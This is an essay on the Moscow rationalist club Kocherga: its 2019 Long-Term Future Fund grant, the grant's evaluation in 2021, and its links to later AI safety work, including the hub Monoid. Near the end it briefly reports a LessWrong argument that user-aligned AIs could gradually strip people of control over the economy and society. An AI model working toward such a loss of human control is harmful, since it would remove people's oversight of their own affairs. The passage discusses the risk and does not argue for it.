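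In Moscow, AI safety has lasted better than effective altruism. Monoid, the city's AI safety hub, chose human values and what a good AI should be aligned with as the theme of its winter solstice evening (*Moscow Secular Winter Solstice 2025*, 2025). A few months later it offered a free course in Russian on testing AI systems, its seventh course on AI safety. Monoid expected 100 to 150 people to enrol, either online or at the hub (*Announcement technical AI safety evals course*).

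## The 2019 grant and the people who went on to alignment work

In the spring of 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Kocherga $50,000, about seven times what the club had raised by crowdfunding in 2017. The fund gave MIRI the same amount in that round, though Kocherga was a café that taught planning and habits and held few events about AI.

### Three applications

When Matyukhin appealed for donations in 2018, several readers asked why he had not gone to EA funders. One thought the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) might give Kocherga a community building grant, though the club's focus on rationality could count against it. Another offered to help him write an application. Matyukhin worried about the law, because Kocherga was a business and running a non-profit in Russia could be politically complicated. In an exchange preserved among Matyukhin's comments, Oliver Habryka, who worked on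 LessWrong and later recommended the grant, told him that most people who received such money were private individuals. Habryka was probably also the reader who pledged $20 a month under the appeal, since the next commenter wrote "Agree with Oli".

According to Matyukhin, he asked CEA for a community building grant in December 2018. He applied outside the normal funding round, and CEA warned him that it would hold his application to a higher standard. It turned him down and invited him to reapply. By February it had capped the budget for the next round at $150,000, and he decided not to compete with EA Russia for a share. He also applied to the EA Meta Fund, which supported the growth of the EA movement and seemed to him the closest match. Its managers were not interested for the time being and referred him back to the community building grant.

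Matyukhin explained all this in the comments on *Kocherga's leaflet*, just after a member of the Long-Term Future Fund suggested that he apply to it. The member had no idea what the other managers would think. Matyukhin replied that he had assumed the fund was "not relevant to us".

The Long-Term Future Fund had taken applications for about a month when it received an unexpected donation of roughly $715,000, and it reopened applications for another two weeks. The round came to $875,150 for 21 grantees, and the donation was equal to about four fifths of that. The managers did not say which grants they would have dropped without it, but a club on the edge of the fund's subject probably had a better chance because the fund had more money to give.

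The first published list, *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019), contained 23 recommendations worth $923,150, which CEA still had to check. Private donors paid for two of them instead, including the plan to give HPMoR to olympiad medallists, which a donor funded before CEA had decided. CEA approved Kocherga's grant, a few months after refusing the club money in December. In December it was judging whether Kocherga was a good use of a community building budget, while in the spring it was checking that a grant somebody else had recommended fitted its charitable aims and was practical to pay. The final list gives 21 March 2019 as the payout date, but the grants were still recommendations in the April post, so Kocherga may have received the money some weeks later.

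### What Matyukhin proposed

The fund published an excerpt from the application. In it Matyukhin described Kocherga as a hub for "rationalists and EAs" that could become a working model for local EA communities around the world. He listed three assumptions:

1. There is a gap between EA groups that hold a monthly meetup and the larger, much more productive communities, and it is hard to close.
2. A systematic way to close it would be very valuable to effective altruism worldwide, and therefore to the long-term future.
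3. Doing so takes a lot of infrastructure, both organisational and technological.

Kocherga's history supports the first assumption, since its EA evenings had drawn five to ten people and its EA team had fallen apart. The third suited Matyukhin, a programmer who had already automated the club's announcements and attendance records. The second mattered most to a fund for the long-term future, but the excerpt covers it least. Matyukhin gave no example of a local group that had grown this way and then done something important for humanity's prospects.

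He wanted to hire two more people and carry out a new community-building strategy, which included new events, a process for starting working groups, and a website where members could announce private meetups or find coaching partners. He also planned to improve and expand the rationality workshops, because they attracted new members and kept up the community's standards of reasoning.

Matyukhin promised to keep "alignment and goodharting issues" in mind. By alignment he meant whether members really shared EA's values, not AI alignment. Goodharting, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, means pursuing a measure so hard that it stops tracking what it was supposed to measure. For example, a club can easily increase the number of people who call themselves effective altruists without gaining anyone who acts on the ideas. The excerpt doesn't mention AI risk. It ends with the need to cover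 the club's expenses "until we become profitable on our own".

### Why Habryka recommended it

Habryka wrote the fund's explanation of the grant. He said at the start of his write-ups that he had tried to give his real reasons, even where others would have been easier to defend in public.

The size of the Russian rationalist community surprised Habryka and suggested to him that some of its organisers were competent. Its members had translated the Sequences and HPMoR, crowdfunded the printing of the novel, and built Kocherga, whose events he thought attracted about 100 people a week. Of these projects, only the café was Matyukhin and Gaibaryan's own work. Habryka concluded from Matyukhin's 2018 post that the team was good at running a space and preserving its culture, and that it took careful thinking seriously.

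He mainly hoped to find out "how talent can flow from Russia" to the communities already working on the long-term future, because he expected the vast majority of intellectual progress, at least in the fields he felt able to judge, to happen in the English-speaking world. He also saw some value in a community that could take up opportunities open only to Russian speakers, particularly in policy on AI and other global risks, though he found such work hard to evaluate. These two hopes are in some tension, because people who move to California to do research are mostly lost to the group in Moscow, while policy work in Russia needs people who stay. Kocherga's EA team had argued over much the same choice in 2016.

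Habryka also had "slightly conflicted feelings" about the Russian rationalists drawing closer to effective altruism. He was excited by Kocherga's emphasis on judgement and thinking skills, which he believed some local and student groups had lost after taking on an EA identity. He thought the organisers had shown good judgement about this so far. But the search for money gave them a reason to change. In August 2018 Matyukhin had presented Kocherga to LessWrong readers as a rationalist community hub, and by the following spring he was writing to an EA fund, offering a model for EA communities.

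Habryka's other doubt was more serious, because the grant was meant to help talent move. He was "not aware of any major insights or unusually talented people from this community". He expected that the language barrier explained much of this, which is plausible, since most of Kocherga's activities were in Russian. But Turchin, whom Habryka didn't mention, had been publishing in English for years and had spoken at the club.

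He noted that the grant would have fitted the EA Meta Fund slightly better, and that his own fund made it because the Meta Fund had declined. He would want to talk more to the organisers and learn more about the Russian communities before making more grants of this kind. He was relying heavily on what Matyukhin had written about his own club.

AI Safety Camp, which brings aspiring alignment researchers together to work on projects, received a smaller grant of $25,000 in the same round. To track results, its organisers sent participants questionnaires straight after each camp and at regular intervals later, and asked about career decisions. The excerpt from Kocherga's application does not include a plan for tracking results.

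### How far $50,000 would go

Habryka called Kocherga "financially self-sustaining" and wrote that it had been largely self-sufficient for four years. It had been open for about three and a half years, and in most months of 2018 it lost money, which Matyukhin covered from his savings. In *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow*, the post that Habryka cited, Matyukhin estimated that he had two or three months of cash left. Habryka may have meant only that the club had survived with hardly any help from donors, which was true. Still, it did not pay for itself, so much of the $50,000 grant was likely to go toward keeping it open rather than expanding it.

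How long the grant could last depends on what it had to cover. The table uses the 2018 figures and an assumed cost of $1,000 a month for each of the two planned hires, the amount Matyukhin was living on.

| What the grant had to cover | Per month | How long $50,000 would last |
|---|---|---|
| All of the club's costs | $8,700 | just under 6 months |
| A large monthly loss | $3,000 | about 17 months |
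| A small monthly loss | $1,000 | 50 months |
| A large loss and two new staff | $5,000 | 10 months |
| A small loss and two new staff | $3,000 | about 17 months |

The grant was also enough to cover 25 months of the $2,000 a month that Matyukhin had said would make him confident of staying open. It was much too small to solve the lease problem, because he had put the full price of the premises at $250,000 and would have seriously considered a mortgage only with $100,000 in hand.

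### The 2021 evaluation

Two years later, in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere tried to find out how the fund's grants had turned out. Ozzie Gooen, who builds forecasting tools and had received $70,000 in the same round as Kocherga, suggested the project. Sempere searched briefly for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, aiming to get most of the value of an evaluation in a fraction of the time. He assessed 23 grants and left out five more because of possible conflicts of interest.

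| Sempere's rating | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere rated Kocherga "as successful as expected", and its grant made up about a third of the money in the grants with that rating. This was one of two individual verdicts he published. He kept the rest private, partly because a wrong one might hurt somebody.

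He found the club difficult to judge as a non-Russian, so he contacted Matyukhin, whose answer supplied nearly all the evidence. Matyukhin said the grant had kept Kocherga running until 2020, after which it became financially independent. The club had moved everything to Zoom about a year earlier and was holding 8 to 12 events a week, with 100 to 120 registrations, and some paid rationality training. Matyukhin had felt somewhat burnt out but had become more optimistic about the club's value from an EA point of view.

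These numbers are close to those from before the pandemic, when the café held 40 to 50 events a month. They amount to roughly 8 to 15 registrations per event. But registering for a free Zoom call takes less effort than travelling across Moscow to a basement café, and people often miss online events they signed up for, so the audience was probably smaller. Financial independence is easier to believe, because a club on Zoom doesn't need rent, cleaning or supplies, which had cost $4,600 a month in 2018, more than half the total.

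The rating shows less than it seems to, because Sempere judged each grant by whether it had achieved its own stated purpose or something similarly valuable, as he explained in reply to a reader. Habryka had hoped for a stronger connection between the Russian community and the rest of the world, with talent and ideas passing between them. Sempere's published assessment contains no evidence on whether this happened. Kocherga had survived, but he concluded that the case for its impact was "pretty similar to the one three years ago".

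Sempere acknowledged the same gap in his other published verdict, on Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. Average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000 after Miles's grant. Sempere rated him "more successful than expected" but added that nobody knew whether the videos had produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which was probably what mattered.

### Looking for the people

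In 2018 Matyukhin thought Kocherga was probably getting more people involved in EA or AI safety, but admitted that the effect was hard to measure. He also wrote that people had changed careers and found jobs because of the club, but did not name them or say what the jobs were. He has not reported whether any of the members who hoped in 2016 to work for MIRI ever did.

The fact that an alignment researcher used to go to Kocherga is not enough to show that it led them into the field. Many visitors came because they had already read Yudkowsky, and some of them would have ended up in alignment anyway. The best evidence would be a researcher's own account of how Kocherga influenced them, but no alignment researcher seems to have published one.

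There may still be people who went from Kocherga to alignment work. Researchers do not usually credit the clubs they went to when they were young, and those who talked about Kocherga probably did so in Russian, in chats that no longer exist. The club might have been able to find out. It had the visiting records of everyone with a membership card, and a program that prompted the receptionist for the attendance at each event. Matyukhin intended to use the card data to see how many visitors kept coming back, but had not done so by 2018. That would have helped with running the café, but only a survey of former members could have shown what they went on to do.

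CFAR was one possible route abroad. A reader of the 2018 post wrote that people at CFAR were very interested in Kocherga's curriculum and would like to meet its graduates at an upcoming workshop in Prague. Matyukhin had applied for a place and financial aid, and was waiting for an answer. He did not write about what happened next.

In the same round as Kocherga's grant, the fund gave $30,000 each to Alex Turner, Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo, all of whom were working on AI alignment. Kocherga received less than two of these grants combined. The fund could reasonably have considered the money well spent if Kocherga had brought even one or two good researchers into the field who would otherwise have done something else. That would be a modest result for a club with hundreds of visitors, but there is no public evidence that Kocherga achieved it.

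Two people with a known connection to the club work on AI risk, but neither is an example of its influence. Turchin was writing about existential risk and helping to organise the Moscow meetups years before Kocherga opened, and he brought the subject to the club's audience.

The other is Mikhail Samin, who launched the crowdfunding campaign for the Russian HPMoR and now runs two small non-profits, the AI Governance and Safety Institute and the AI Safety and Governance Fund. He has also donated more than $60,000 to MIRI. Kocherga handed out his books in Moscow, but this practical connection doesn't explain why he chose this work. His institute focuses more on public understanding than on technical research. It makes advertisements and teaching materials about the risk of extinction from AI, and some of its early advertisements brought readers to its website for about ten cents a click.

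Samin also bought 1,500 copies of a Russian edition of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on AI risk by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and emailed about 1,700 of the olympiad winners who had been sent HPMoR to offer them the book. Within days he had sent out 173 printed copies and 43 electronic ones, so about one winner in eight had accepted. These readers have no known connection with Kocherga, but their response shows that some people who receive the novel will later accept a serious book about AI.

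### Squiggle Hub and Monoid

Matyukhin went on to work on Squiggle Hub, a free, open-source website where people write and share estimates in Squiggle, a simple programming language that handles ranges as well as single numbers. For example, someone could enter Kocherga's monthly loss as $1,000 to $3,000, divide the $50,000 grant by it, and see how likely the money was to last one year or three. He had tried to encourage something similar at the club with prediction markets and yudcoins. People can use Squiggle to think about AI risk or almost anything else, but building it is not alignment research.

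Monoid, the AI safety hub in Moscow, is much more relevant. Its chief executive, Meriton, is also called Slava but is not Matyukhin.

Meriton has argued on LessWrong that if each AI faithfully served its own user, people would be happy with the goals their AIs pursued, but not necessarily with the consequences, because everyone else's AI would be pursuing goals too. Meriton suggested that people might gradually lose control of the economy and society, and that in the early stages each of them could feel more powerful than before.

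Like Kocherga, Monoid has a space in Moscow where people can attend events, and some of its visitors may once have been Kocherga regulars. But there is no public evidence that Kocherga's members founded Monoid, and neither Meriton nor Matyukhin is known to have called it Kocherga's successor.
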